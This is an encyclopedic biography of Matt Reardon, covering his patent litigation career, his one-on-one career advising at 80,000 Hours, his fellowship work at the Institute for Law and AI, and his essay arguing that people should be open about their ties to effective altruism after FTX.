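# Matt Reardon: from patent law to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Law and AI, and effective altruism groups

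## Legal training, patent litigation and the move toward effective altruism

Matt Reardon is an American former patent litigator who moved from law into effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. He practised at the law firm Sidley Austin in Chicago, then became a one-on-one career advisor at 80,000 Hours, a London charity that advises people on high-impact careers. After leaving 80,000 Hours, he ran programs at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which researches the legal questions that advanced AI raises. In 2026 he and Sarah Bluhm founded the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), which coaches the organizers of university EA groups.

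Exact dates for most of these jobs are not public, so some can only be estimated. Reardon announced his move to LawAI in a farewell podcast that 80,000 Hours recorded in early October 2024. He had been at the charity for three years, so he must have joined around autumn 2021. According to an event notice from EA NYC, a New York effective altruism group, he had spent three years in litigation before that, which would put his start at the firm sometime in 2018. The order of the four jobs comes from his profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he posts as Mjreard. The date he left LawAI is unknown. He is easy to confuse with Matt Beard, another 80,000 Hours advisor, who came from Canadian politics.

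### Effective altruism, 80,000 Hours and AI safety

People in effective altruism use evidence to work out where their limited money and time would help others most. They compare problems before choosing one, and give priority to problems that are large, where extra work would make a difference, and that few people are already working on. The usual candidates include extreme poverty, the treatment of animals and risks to the survival of humanity. Reardon guessed in 2024 that between 5,000 and 15,000 people were closely engaged in the movement.

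Writing as Mjreard, Reardon described effective altruism more modestly than most, calling it "common sense morality+". On this view, ordinary decency leaves many people with time and energy to spare. Those who want to do more good should use it to raise welfare, and should care about scale, so that helping a thousand people counts for far more than helping ten.

80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, applies this thinking to careers and is named for the number of hours in a typical working life. It publishes a career guide, runs a job board and a podcast, and offers free calls with advisors. In *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question session on the Forum in September 2023, Reardon's colleague Abigail Hoskin wrote that the charity ranked risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem but did not think everyone should work on it.

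AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through technical research, policy or law. Reardon came to it from an unusual political position. On the podcast he described himself as the most conservative member of 80,000 Hours, and he has considerable sympathy for the view that accumulating rules slow economic growth. He argued that the people who build most technologies control them well, and that regulators do best to leave those technologies alone. But he thought some light regulation made sense for AI, because its builders may be unable to control it and the damage could be catastrophic.

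### Education and first involvement

Reardon earned his bachelor's degree at Northeastern Illinois University in Chicago, where he studied philosophy and economics, according to his LawAI staff page. He then earned a J.D. at Harvard Law School.

At Harvard, Reardon led the law school's effective altruism student group, HLS Effective Altruism. The group describes itself as a community of law students who want to use evidence and careful reasoning to address the world's most pressing problems, such as extreme poverty and existential risks from emerging technologies. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023) mentions other effective altruism groups at the university for undergraduates and for the graduate school of arts and sciences.

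The earliest dated evidence of Reardon's involvement in effective altruism comes from EAGx Boston, a one-day conference held on April 21, 2018. In 2024, his Forum profile, under the username Mjreard, listed the organizers' review, *EAGx Boston 2018 Postmortem*, among his posts. The organizers had planned the conference in three months, and they advised their successors to make one person responsible for each task, have someone take notes, and meet at least weekly. The profile suggests that Reardon was one of them, though the opening of the review refers to them only as "we". If he joined Sidley Austin in 2018, the conference took place during his last months of law school.

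Reardon ran an effective altruism student group, and probably helped to run a conference, before he practised law, so his move to 80,000 Hours in 2021 was a return to a movement he already knew. He has not publicly said that he worked at Sidley to earn money to give away or to gain experience for later use, though his earlier involvement could suggest either.

The public record does not show how Reardon first came across effective altruism or why he left law. In the farewell podcast, he gave reasons for leaving 80,000 Hours but not for leaving law.

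Reardon compared the legal profession with effective altruism. He said the profession settled its norms in the early 19th century and has changed surprisingly little since. Lawyers also respect every kind of legal work, so as a patent litigator he could meet an immigration or constitutional lawyer and each would find the other's work worthwhile. People in effective altruism, by contrast, start with every problem in the world and narrow the list as fast as they can. Reardon spoke of his old profession without complaint. Someone who cares a lot about which problems matter most might well find its culture frustrating, but it is only a guess that he did.

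### Patent litigation at Sidley Austin

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Patent litigators represent either the owner or the company accused of infringing that right in court. The numbered sentences at the end of a patent, called claims, define what the invention covers. The judge first decides what any disputed words in the claims mean. The two sides then argue over whether the accused product fits those words, and whether the patent should have been issued, given what engineers already knew when the inventor applied. At a large firm, partners run the case, while junior lawyers do much of the research, read the other side's documents, draft briefs and help prepare expert witnesses.

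Reardon has not described his cases or duties at the firm. He recalled being "much humbler" there than at 80,000 Hours, among partners and fellow associates who had been doing the work for decades and had better grades than he did.

Reardon drew on his experience of legal research when he later advised other Forum users on a list of research questions. He recommended paid databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, which he thought could also be useful to non-lawyers. He explained that someone has objected to almost every activity and hired lawyers to find a law against it. The judge who hears the case then writes an opinion that explains the law in fairly plain words and applies it to real facts. A researcher who can think of a close enough analogy can start from that opinion instead of an abstract statute. Reardon's examples were 3D-printed firearms and squatting on patents. He presented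 this as advice from "the little slice of the world I know" and warned that the tools cost at least $150 a month.

His other habit is reading a text as an opponent would. Asked on the podcast what lawyers add to AI policy, he said that policy researchers know roughly what they want and have some wording for it. A lawyer, he said, asks how someone who dislikes the policy would interpret that wording and challenge it under existing law, and then rewrites it. This closely resembles what patent litigators do with claims, although Reardon did not make the comparison.

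In the same conversation, he gave the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor had just vetoed. As Reardon read it, the bill clarified that developers of powerful AI models would be liable for serious harm the models caused. He worried about how the veto would be used in court. If a company releases a model, several others modify it in turn, and the last person in the chain uses it to do damage, a judge must decide whether the original developer is too far removed to be responsible. The developer's lawyers could now cite the failed bill as a sign that lawmakers wanted a tight causal link. Reardon thought this would be weak evidence, but that the lawyers would certainly use it.

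The example also showed how rusty he was. He relied on a comparison with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, then admitted he did not know its wording. By then he had been out of law for more than three years, and he said he had lost touch with the profession's vocabulary and status games.

The clearest link on record between Reardon's legal work and his career advising is subject knowledge. Hoskin introduced him in the 2023 question session as a lawyer who could talk in depth about careers in law, government and policy, especially in the United States. Litigation presumably also taught him to prepare from a file, ask pointed questions and notice when someone dodges them, all of which an advisor needs. Reardon has not credited the firm with any of that.

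### Earning to give as a lawyer

Reardon's most specific argument about legal careers concerns earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate a large share of the income. 80,000 Hours once made this its main advice but later moved away from it. In March 2024, a Harvard undergraduate published an op-ed recommending it to fellow students, and Reardon, then still an advisor, replied on the Forum.

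He wrote that earning to give can "strictly dominate" some other options. He gave the example of a fourth- or fifth-year associate at a large firm, who could fund two full public defender posts with 25 to 30% of their salary. A student torn between the two careers could therefore choose the firm, fund two defenders instead of becoming one, and still live very well.

Reardon's comment gives no salary figures, but for 25 to 30% of an associate's salary to fund two public defenders, the associate must earn roughly seven to eight times what one defender costs. When he wrote, the largest US firms paid about $310,000 in the fourth year and $365,000 in the fifth, before bonuses, so his percentages yield between $78,000 and $110,000 a year. New public defenders typically earned something like $60,000 to $70,000, plus benefits. Reardon's example is therefore optimistic, though on base salary alone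 the donation would still cover one post and part of a second. Two posts at $65,000 each would take 36 to 42% of the associate's salary. A fifth-year associate who also gave 30% of a good bonus could come close to funding both, as long as the defenders were beginners in offices that did not pay especially well.

This calculation assumes that one defender is as good as another. A Forum user objected that a very talented and dedicated defender might do more good than the two or three extra ones the donation would pay for. Reardon agreed that people are far from interchangeable, and said the calculation was mainly useful for showing how wide the options are. He added, as a view he did not fully endorse, that lawyers and doctors who serve one client at a time are much less likely than software engineers to be ten times better than average. If he is right, the objection is somewhat weaker for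 defenders.

A second doubt is whether associates would actually give the money, which people at Harvard Law School had already debated ten years earlier. In 2014 Bill Barlow, a member of the effective altruism group that Reardon later led, argued in a student newspaper that graduates should join big firms and donate. *Lawyering to Give*, a reply to Barlow's critics, attributes their scorn to a single assumption that nobody who goes into corporate law would really give away 25% of a salary. The group's results at the time were encouraging but small. About 40 second-year students, a little over 5% of the class, pledged 1% of their summer earnings. Reardon's associate would have to give at least 25 times that share every year.

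Reardon did not think earning to give was the best a Harvard student could do. In the same comment, he wrote that better options exist but are "just harder to carve out and evaluate", and he offered entrepreneurship as the model. He argued that people drawn to social good tend to be modest and want to be rank-and-file workers, so too few of them will start a project, expand it and persuade funders to back it. He thought plenty of rich people would support a clever project with an exciting leader even if it made no profit, but that they lacked good proposals, which students have four years to come up with.

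By the farewell podcast that October, he was using almost the same phrase to argue the opposite. He said that for someone really ambitious, direct work (a job spent on the problem itself) "kind of strictly dominates" earning to give. His evidence was GiveWell, which researches the most effective charities. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, could have spent their careers at the hedge fund Bridgewater and risen nearly to the top, but they would still have given away only a small fraction of what the grantmaker Open Philanthropy now can. By Reardon's account, Open Philanthropy exists because a very large donor noticed how good GiveWell was. One success on that scale is weak evidence of what usually happens when people try, though Reardon set a high bar for who should hear this advice and was unsure that he met it himself.

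The two claims are more compatible than their wording suggests, since the first compares donating with an ordinary job and the second compares it with founding an exceptional organization. Most people will never found an organization like GiveWell, and in a later comment Mjreard concluded that earning to give is the right main route for most people now in effective altruism. He wrote that the movement praises direct work too much, so people who fail to get such jobs feel unvalued and drift away. Others, he argued, stretch the definition of a high-impact organization to include their own employer, when they could do more good by working in a conventional job and donating to the best existing charities.

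## One-on-one career advising at 80,000 Hours

Reardon mostly advised people one at a time, over video. The team of advisors that Hoskin introduced in September 2023 came from different professions. She came from neuroscience, Sudhanshu Kasewa from machine learning and Anemone Franz from medicine, and Reardon covered law and policy. Michelle Hutchinson, who had co-founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, ran the team and did not take calls.

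In 2023, Reardon was working on marketing and improvements to the service as well as advising calls. On his Forum profile in 2024, under the username Mjreard, he described his work as "calls, lead gen [finding people who might apply], application reviewing, and public speaking". LawAI later described him as a product manager responsible for the growth and quality of the advising service. It is unknown when he took that title, and it may just be another name for the same duties.

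Reardon was working at 80,000 Hours by April 2022, when it sent him to a student retreat. This fits his own count of three years there. In October 2024 he expected to stay a few more weeks, and he had left by the time he recorded an introduction to his farewell episode, so he most likely left in late 2024.

### Finding applicants and choosing among them

People came to the service through the charity's articles, podcast and YouTube advertisements, and through friends and effective altruism groups. Reardon wrote that only about a third of the people who attended effective altruism conferences had ever applied for a call, even though calls were free and conferences cost both organizers and participants far more. He thought many suitable people had heard of advising once, put it off and forgotten about it.

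The team therefore tried paying for referrals. In one scheme, it gave Forum readers a personal link to share, and anyone whose link led to two calls had a chance to win the cost of attending a professional conference, up to $5,000. In 2024, it offered ten career development grants of $5,000 each for people who successfully referred at least two friends.

The grants attracted fewer people than Reardon had hoped. In the discussion of *One month left to win $5,000 career grants from 80k*, he reported that the scheme was close to its worst case, in which ten referrers qualified with two calls each. That would mean spending $50,000 on 20 calls, or $2,500 a call. He put this at within about seven times the average cost, which implies that an ordinary call cost very roughly $400. He hoped to bring the cost down to two or three times the average in the final month, which would have taken about 40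 to 70 calls in total. He took responsibility for the shortfall and said he had substantially overestimated how many people he could reach.

A Forum user doubted that the scheme would find the right people. The user argued that committed members of the movement would have applied already and complete newcomers would probably be turned down, which left people who knew about a free service and had chosen not to use it. Reardon replied that these people were close to ideal, and that he wanted exactly the kind of person who would take a call "if someone leaned on you a bit." He thought advising makes the most difference to people who are only modestly engaged, who have done some reading but know just one or two others in the movement.

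He also defended the price. He wrote that hiring managers often say their best candidate is 25% better than the second best. If the job pays $100,000 a year, getting the best candidate into it is worth at least $25,000 in the first year, or half the scheme's cost. To cover the full cost, two of the 20 calls would have to put the best person into a job that the runner-up would otherwise have taken. Reardon accepted that advising would deserve only part of the credit, which raises the number needed. He also pointed out that careers last for decades and that good organizations often pay people less than their work is worth to funders, which lowers it. One success in ten calls still seems a lot to expect, but the stakes he described make the experiment easier to understand.

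Applying took about ten minutes, and Reardon thought it worthwhile for anyone who had found some of the charity's material interesting and was unsure about their long-run career. Applicants needed to want to do good and to care how much good they did. They did not have to identify with effective altruism or, strictly, be open to working on existential risks, although these risks were the team's priority and the subject it knew best.

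Reardon helped read the applications. The charity has since automated the first stage of the review. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, staff developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. If those totals cover the same period, about three in ten applications led to a call, though repeat applications and calls would change the figure.

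### The call and the work around it

According to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, successful applicants receive a link to book a call and a request for more information. In the years before Reardon joined, the preparation document covered which options people were considering and why, what kinds of roles suited them, and what they were most unsure about. Some reported that filling it in was useful by itself. This makes the effect of the conversation hard to isolate, since a person might have made the same decision just from answering the questions.

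Michelle Hutchinson (2020) said on the charity's podcast that advisors use the call to try to help people identify their most plausible paths and the uncertainties that matter in choosing between them. They also suggest reading and make introductions. Advisors do not have to repeat the charity's official views, and they can respond to one person's skills and circumstances in a way that articles written for thousands of readers cannot.

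Reardon's most common advice was to be clear about ultimate goals. He often asked people why they wanted to do some particular thing. They gave a reason that was not itself one of their basic priorities, and when he asked why that mattered, many would "more or less draw a blank". He thought people needed some answer to be able to tell later whether they had chosen well. He also regularly warned against fixating on immediate impact. People are drawn to whatever sounds ambitious for the problem of the moment, he wrote, and may give up better future opportunities for work that does not suit them.

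Full-time advisors made only about 400 calls a year, which Reardon said often surprised people who imagined five a day. He estimated that each advisee took 2.25 hours of focused work, including preparation, the call itself, notes, research on new questions, introductions and follow-up emails. That comes to 900 hours, about half of a normal working year. Advisors spent the rest following job markets, improving their knowledge, marketing and assessing the service's impact. At 400 calls a year, three years of full-time advising would amount to about 1,200 calls. Reardon's own total was probably well below that, given his other duties.

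A participant in the 2023 question session had heard that the calls were a waste of time because advisors "just tell everyone to go into AI safety". The team denied this but had no statistics to disprove it, because it did not track what share of people its advisors thought should enter the field. One advisor acknowledged that the team was more likely to point people toward AI safety than away from it, partly because many applicants already wanted to work on the charity's top problems. Another advisor has conceded on the Forum that the service was once too prescriptive and that advisors can seem to favor a field simply because they know more about it.

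People who did want to work on AI safety faced a different problem, competition for places. One participant had applied to at least five fellowships, all with many times more applicants than places. The team suggested entering the field through ordinary academic or software engineering jobs, or considering governance, where it saw more openings. Reardon, writing as Mjreard, argued that people confuse the high bar for being hired with the low bar for contributing. He thought that someone who believes AI is the most important problem should try to contribute more, whether or not anyone employs them to do it. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it does little to help people support themselves.

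Reardon wrote that he tended to seek out big-picture arguments about AI that he found easy to follow, and neglected the technical question of whether particular alignment methods and tests make sense, though he thought that question was more important. This weakness was tolerable in an advisor on law and policy whose team included a former machine learning engineer, but it limits how much weight to give his views on technical careers.

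### How the charity measured results

The simplest evidence is how people rated their calls. In the 2023 session one advisor, probably Hoskin, reported that 97% of their respondents gave at least a four on a seven-point scale, where four meant "somewhat useful", and 75% gave a six or seven. These are good scores, but they cover only one advisor's calls and measure satisfaction, which can differ from a call's effect on what someone does.

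80,000 Hours cared more about whether people changed careers. In the notes to its 2018 annual review, it defined a "significant plan change" as a case where someone reported shifting their career plans because of the charity and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff found these cases through surveys and by asking advisees. They scored each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, or gave it a negative score if they thought it had done harm. The score depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much the person's impact had grown.

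A change worth one point was meant to be about as valuable as persuading one more typical person to pledge a share of their income to charity. A junior role at an effective altruism organization might earn ten points. A promising position in one of the charity's priority fields, such as AI strategy research, could earn 100, which staff originally meant to match a donation of $1 million to $10 million. Staff had awarded 1,000 points only once.

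One of the review's examples is Caleb W, a policy advisor in the New Zealand government who already wanted to work on existential risk when he applied for advice in 2017. His advisor discussed graduate programs abroad and introduced him to people who were applying to them. He went on to a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, and estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. Nobody can observe what he would have done otherwise, so judging the effect of the advice depended heavily on his own guess.

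The charity also explained why its method divides credit badly. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping Sally to change career, another spends one hour, and she needed both groups' help to change. Each group can then claim the entire change, which is far too generous to the second. If either group's help would have been enough, neither gets any credit, because she would have changed career with only the other's help. The charity had not found a better system.

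Most people behind the highly rated changes had been in contact with 80,000 Hours for several years and in several ways, which makes it hard to judge any one advisor's effect. A successful advisee of Reardon's might have read the website, listened to the podcast and met a future employer at a conference, all before the call. The 2018 scores cover the whole charity and predate him by almost three years. It is unclear how much of the scoring system was still in use when he arrived, but effects on careers remained difficult to measure. Arden Koehler, who led the charity's website, wrote in 2023 that they are hard to discover and often take years to appear.

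### The Midwest retreat

One of Reardon's early assignments outside calls, better documented than most of his work, was a joint retreat held on April 8–10, 2022, by effective altruism groups at Northwestern, the University of Chicago, the University of Michigan and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About 40 people attended. Half were promising newer members, most of whom had just finished an introductory discussion course, and half were invited organizers and professionals. The hosts worried that their groups offered plenty of discussion but no obvious next step, so they devoted the Saturday to career planning. When they asked 80,000 Hours for help, it offered Reardon's assistance.

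The organizers planned Reardon's workshop as the high point of the weekend, but he caught COVID and led the career sessions by video. They thanked him for following through. They thought having an 80,000 Hours advisor made the session seem "far more prestigious", and that he ran it better than an undergraduate would have.

Attendees were less enthusiastic. They gave the career planning workshop an average of 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4 for a panel of professionals, 3.6 for arranged one-on-one conversations and 3.5 for the time set aside to start on their plans. Some named the workshop among the most valuable parts of the weekend and others among the least. The score is weak evidence of Reardon's skill, because only 15 people answered the survey and a remote session is at a disadvantage at an in-person retreat. The retreat also produced no usable evidence of career changes, since only seven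 people answered the follow-up question about how likely they were to pursue a high-impact career.

### "Actually After Hours" and leaving the charity

The idea for Reardon's podcast came from a different retreat, which 80,000 Hours held for its staff in 2023. He wanted to complement the charity's long-running interview show, hosted by Rob Wiblin, with something "low stakes" and "freewheeling", in which colleagues sat together in the London office and anyone could ask anything. "Actually After Hours" became the charity's first video podcast filmed in person at its headquarters. It had a news section for a while, but Reardon took so long to release episodes that the news was out of date. He later thought the conversations were a little more abstract than he had intended.

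On the final episode, Reardon discussed changing jobs with Koehler and Conor Barnes, who ran the charity's job board. He argued that people often get stuck in roles that someone else would do better. They were the best candidate when hired and they do solid work, but social ties then make it awkward for either side to reconsider. He thought this was worse at nonprofits, which have no profit figure by which to tell that an employee is in the wrong place. In much of his advising, he tried to get people to ask whether they were in the right role.

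Koehler doubted that people in effective altruism stay in their jobs for too long. She said they move often in search of growth, and each time their employer has to hire and train someone new. A better replacement may also be impossible to find. Barnes added that calling someone the wrong person for a role ignores the downsides of switching. Reardon agreed that these downsides were real, but he did not want organizations to hold back from recruiting one another's staff. He thought that 80,000 Hours and similar groups should bring in more people from outside. That would ease the shortage in the long run, but an advisor speaking to someone with a good job today still has to consider the downsides of moving them.

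His own departure was an example. He said he did his job at 80,000 Hours well but had stopped growing in it. He largely blamed his early mishandling of a disagreement with Hutchinson, his manager, about the direction of advising. He had let it sour the work when he should have looked for goals they shared. He noted that Huon Porteous, who had joined a year after him, was already on a path to leadership. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* now lists Porteous as director of career services.

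Reardon concluded from this that a new employee should adopt the manager's vision for a year or so and try to carry it out well, because the manager is the person who will vouch for them, and their own disagreements will count for more afterward. He recognized that people who act on someone else's views every day may end up holding them, so he proposed setting aside a day each month or quarter to write down what they would do if they were in charge. Koehler found it odd to do this privately and said a good manager would want to read the document and argue with it. Reardon agreed that this was the ideal, but said he had in mind cases where the employee and manager could not resolve their differences.

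### Advice for the exceptional

Reardon set out a more general theory of career advice in Forum comments from around the time he founded NEST. Much of the advice in effective altruism urges people to be ambitious and to help build new fields, although many who follow it will fail. He thought this was the right bet because exceptionally talented people lose far more by following advice meant for the average person than average people lose by following advice meant for the exceptional. He argued that advisors cannot tell each group which advice to take, because people misjudge their own abilities in both directions. They also cannot cover every case with qualifications, because "the more you caveat and qualify your advice, the less it gets through".

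Another user agreed that advisors behave this way but thought they were wrong to. The user argued that exceptionally talented people should be exceptionally good at ignoring bad advice, so cautious guidance meant for everyone else should not hurt them. Mjreard granted that this was at least partly true, but replied that a smart person who hears advice that does not apply to them may sensibly stop listening to the advisor. He argued that an advisor gets only a few chances to make contact and should not use them for the less valuable message.

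That is a good reason to put the ambitious message first, but it does not show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Reardon did not estimate how many people fail for each one who succeeds, or how much failure hurts them. Unqualified calls to ambition also seem likely to increase the number of people who fail to get direct work and drift away, a problem he worried about elsewhere. His argument is strongest for articles and talks, where everyone gets the same message. In a call, the advisor has read the person's application and can ask about past results, so has less need to choose between inspiring the few who might succeed and protecting everyone else. Reardon came closer to this individual approach on the podcast, where he wanted people to consider their own track record before aiming for an outsized success.

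Matt Beard of 80,000 Hours wrote on the Forum that Reardon "might actually be the person who counterfactually changed my life more than anyone", meaning compared with what would have happened otherwise. He added that Reardon therefore "gets naming rights", apparently a joke about their shared first name. Beard did not say what Reardon had done. A career call is an obvious guess, given the job Beard went on to take, but a friendship or a well-timed introduction would explain the comment just as well.

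## Fellowships for lawyers and the argument for openness about effective altruism

Reardon worked with lawyers again at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank that does research and advises governments, international organizations and companies. According to LawAI, he was a program manager who oversaw its research fellowships, recruiting and outreach to other organizations. On the Forum in 2025, Mjreard described the job as building fellowships and "public-facing educational programming for lawyers". It is unclear what the teaching consisted of or how many lawyers it reached.

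The job was much like advising. At 80,000 Hours, Reardon had looked for capable people who had half considered working on AI, but he could offer them little more than a conversation. A fellowship gives these people several weeks of paid work in the field, which is a much better test of whether the work suits them.

### How the fellowships work

Fellows work full time with a mentor from LawAI's research staff. They agree on a topic together, and the fellow has a good deal of freedom in what to produce, such as a law review article or a policy brief. Some fellows instead do legal research for several staff projects, and some help advise policymakers. Fellows also attend team meetings, present their work and comment on one another's research.

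LawAI's first winter fellowship, for which applications closed in October 2025, is the program that best fits Reardon's description of his job. He was building fellowships that year, though no source credits him with designing this one. According to LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US)*, fellows worked remotely for at least eight consecutive weeks between January 26 and May 8, 2026. They earned $1,500 a week, roughly a third of what a large American law firm pays a summer associate, for a total of $12,000 to $22,500. LawAI also offered to cover up to a week of travel to meet its staff or attend events.

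Applicants filled in a 20-minute form, answered interview questions about AI and society in their own time, and then spoke to a researcher for 40 to 50 minutes. They did not need experience in AI research. LawAI urged people to apply even if they doubted they were qualified, because promising candidates often underrate themselves.

LawAI set the terms for its summer 2027 fellowships after Reardon's time there. Its *Seasonal Fellowships* describes three tracks, and LawAI regularly considers people without legal training only for Legal Frontiers.

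| Track | Who can apply | Where | Weekly pay | Payment for moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law | People who have studied or practised US law | Washington, DC | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| EU law | People who have studied or practised EU law | Cambridge, UK | £1,000 | £7,000 |
| Legal Frontiers | Mostly experts in US, EU or UK law and policy, plus some researchers from fields such as economics and computer science | Mainly remote | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the UK and EU | Varies by location |

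The US track lasts ten weeks, so a fellow who moves to Washington receives $30,000 before tax. LawAI strongly prefers fellows to come in person because it thinks much of the benefit comes from meeting its team and other people who work on policy. It also pays $1,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate, according to LawAI's *Summer Fellowship (US)*. This resembles the referral schemes Reardon's team ran at 80,000 Hours, but nothing on record connects him to it.

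Former summer fellows have taken jobs at the US Department of Commerce, AI companies, universities and think tanks, including LawAI. LawAI does not say how many. Some fellows were already experienced lawyers or academics and might have found similar work without a fellowship.

### FTX and the "EA-adjacent" label

While at LawAI, Reardon also argued publicly that people in effective altruism should stop hiding their connection to it. He traced the habit to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022.

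FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was probably the best-known effective altruist. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, drew him into it when he was a student. Bankman-Fried became a billionaire and one of the movement's largest funders. *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, an essay on the political scientist Yascha Mounk's site, recounts that he misappropriated much of the money customers had entrusted to FTX and spent lavishly while professing to live modestly. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

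The people who ran FTX's main grant program, including MacAskill, resigned within days of the collapse. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues could promise worried grantees only to try to answer questions in a personal capacity. Reardon later estimated that the money behind the movement had fallen from more than $40 billion to less than half of that in two or three days.

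In his account, people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before the collapse began to say they were "EA-adjacent" after it. He found a good example in a March 2025 *Wired* article by Steven Levy about the AI company Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

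Forum users found this hard to believe. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who had joined Anthropic that January, and Askell was once married to MacAskill. The pseudonymous burner2 (2025) listed many other ties in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Askell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among the first 70 people to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, sat on a trust with significant formal power over the company.

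Reardon commented on burner2's post within hours and then set out his case in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025), which he labelled "incomplete speculation". He thought it was fine to stop using the label, or to discuss AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but he objected to dodging direct questions about the connection. People usually ask because they already know about it, he argued, so a dodge is unlikely to fool them and makes an innocent association look guilty. He suggested answers that were true but kept some distance. For example, an Anthropic executive could say that she had been involved for several years and still sympathized with the core ideas, but saw the company's work as distinct from them.

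He also wanted people to speak up because he thought that if everyone who can safely drop the label does so, those who keep it look worse. Ben West, who had worked at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, made a related argument in burner2's thread: if organizations take staff and funding from the movement without acknowledging the benefit, people will underfund the shared work that produced it.

Reardon suggested that clever people handled an easy question so badly because many had learned at university to fear guilt by association, or had hired public relations staff who gave them timid advice. Others, he thought, had privately redefined effective altruism as something extreme so that they could truthfully deny belonging to it. But he mostly blamed trauma. People who had built their lives around the movement saw it rise very fast and then nearly collapse, and they assumed that everyone else was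 as preoccupied with the scandal as they were.

This is a plausible guess about some people, but Reardon had no interviews or surveys to support it. He also wavered on how harshly to judge the two women. He wrote that most people would think it fair to call their statements lies, then added in a footnote that he was not calling them lies himself and that *Wired* might have quoted the women unfairly.

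### Could the movement have prevented the fraud?

Reardon's explanation depends partly on the guilt being misplaced. He argued that the community at large, and certainly the people now distancing themselves, could not have prevented the fraud.

For ordinary members this is surely right. They had no access to FTX's accounts, and professional investors such as Sequoia and Temasek missed the fraud despite having large sums of their own at stake. It is less clear for the movement's leaders. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023) confirmed from his own experience that about half the employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, quit in early 2018. *Time* reported that several leaders, including MacAskill and Karnofsky, later received warnings about Bankman-Fried. Even if the leaders could not have stopped him from taking customers' money, they might have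 relied on him and praised him less. Reardon's essay does not discuss the warnings.

### Objections to the trauma theory

One Forum user thought many people had left because they felt betrayed, believing that leaders had either known FTX was suspect and kept quiet or been too incompetent to notice. This user had dropped the label earlier, after raising concerns about an influential blogger's politics with CEA staff and others and getting what seemed a very weak response. Another user replied that the concerns rested on factual mistakes. The first user answered that even a mistaken sense of betrayal explains why someone leaves, which seems right. Reardon apparently did not respond to this point. It exposes a significant gap in his theory, because someone who has lost trust in a movement's leaders can drop its name without being ashamed or traumatized.

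The same commenter argued that the label is confusing because it covers factions that disagree, so calling yourself an effective altruist can be like telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. Reardon had partly anticipated this in the essay, writing that most people who ask mean something simple, such as the people who go to the conferences and write on the Forum, and that anyone using a narrower definition has to explain it. Such an explanation works well in conversation but is harder to get across in a newspaper interview, where the journalist chooses which sentence to print.

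A British user said that many people in the field, themselves included, had avoided the label before 2020. They thought of effective altruism as a question and saw little sense in making it an identity. Reardon called "I don't do labels" a "bullshit non-response", because a speaker can always say how far a label applies. He said nobody would give that answer when asked about their relationship to Nazism. Another user countered that plenty of people who detest fascism would still hesitate to call themselves antifascists, because the word suggests activism and membership of particular groups. Reardon's reply may show that "I don't do labels" is a poor answer, but it doesn't show that FTX caused people to give it.

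Others thought Anthropic's staff might simply disagree with the movement about AI. Many effective altruists consider it an open question whether anyone should try to build highly advanced AI, and Anthropic is already trying. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote in burner2's thread that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from within the movement. Reardon does not seem to have answered this point either. Such disagreement is a good explanation for why Amodei might not identify with effective altruism, but it doesn't explain well why she would say she was no expert on it.

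A user pointed out that Askell displays her giving pledge on her personal website, which would be odd if she wanted to hide it. Reardon conceded that he had failed to explain how little of this behavior was deliberate. He saw it as a habit of becoming "scared/cagey/distant" whenever the subject came up in public.

### Whether outsiders care

Reardon's advice assumed that being open about effective altruism carried little risk. In burner2's thread he wrote that "no one cares about EA except EAs and some obviously bad faith critics". He had plenty of experience with such critics, and in *JWS's Shortform* the Forum user JWS praised him for consistently pushing back on X against some of the most egregious attacks when few people found it pleasant.

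Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Reardon was wrong about outsiders. He said many people in technology disliked effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried and because they believed, falsely in his view, that it was behind the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. Reardon admitted he had overstated his claim but still disagreed. He guessed that at most about 20% of people in technology had heard of the movement and that few of them gave it much thought. Nanda replied that he meant AI companies in Silicon Valley, where he thought the figure was higher. Neither offered data, but the opinion of people at those companies matters a great deal to an Anthropic executive.

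By September 2026, Trump administration officials were campaigning against effective altruism, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini connect the attacks to the administration's opposition to AI regulation, and say officials hope to discredit wider fears about AI by tying them to an unpopular group.

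Reardon's claim that hardly anyone cared is therefore out of date, at least for Washington. The attacks fit his description of critics who use guilt by association. They also suggest that distancing offers little protection, since years of it did not stop officials from targeting the movement. But he had called the stakes of the question low, and an executive whose company needs government contracts or favorable rules could no longer assume that.

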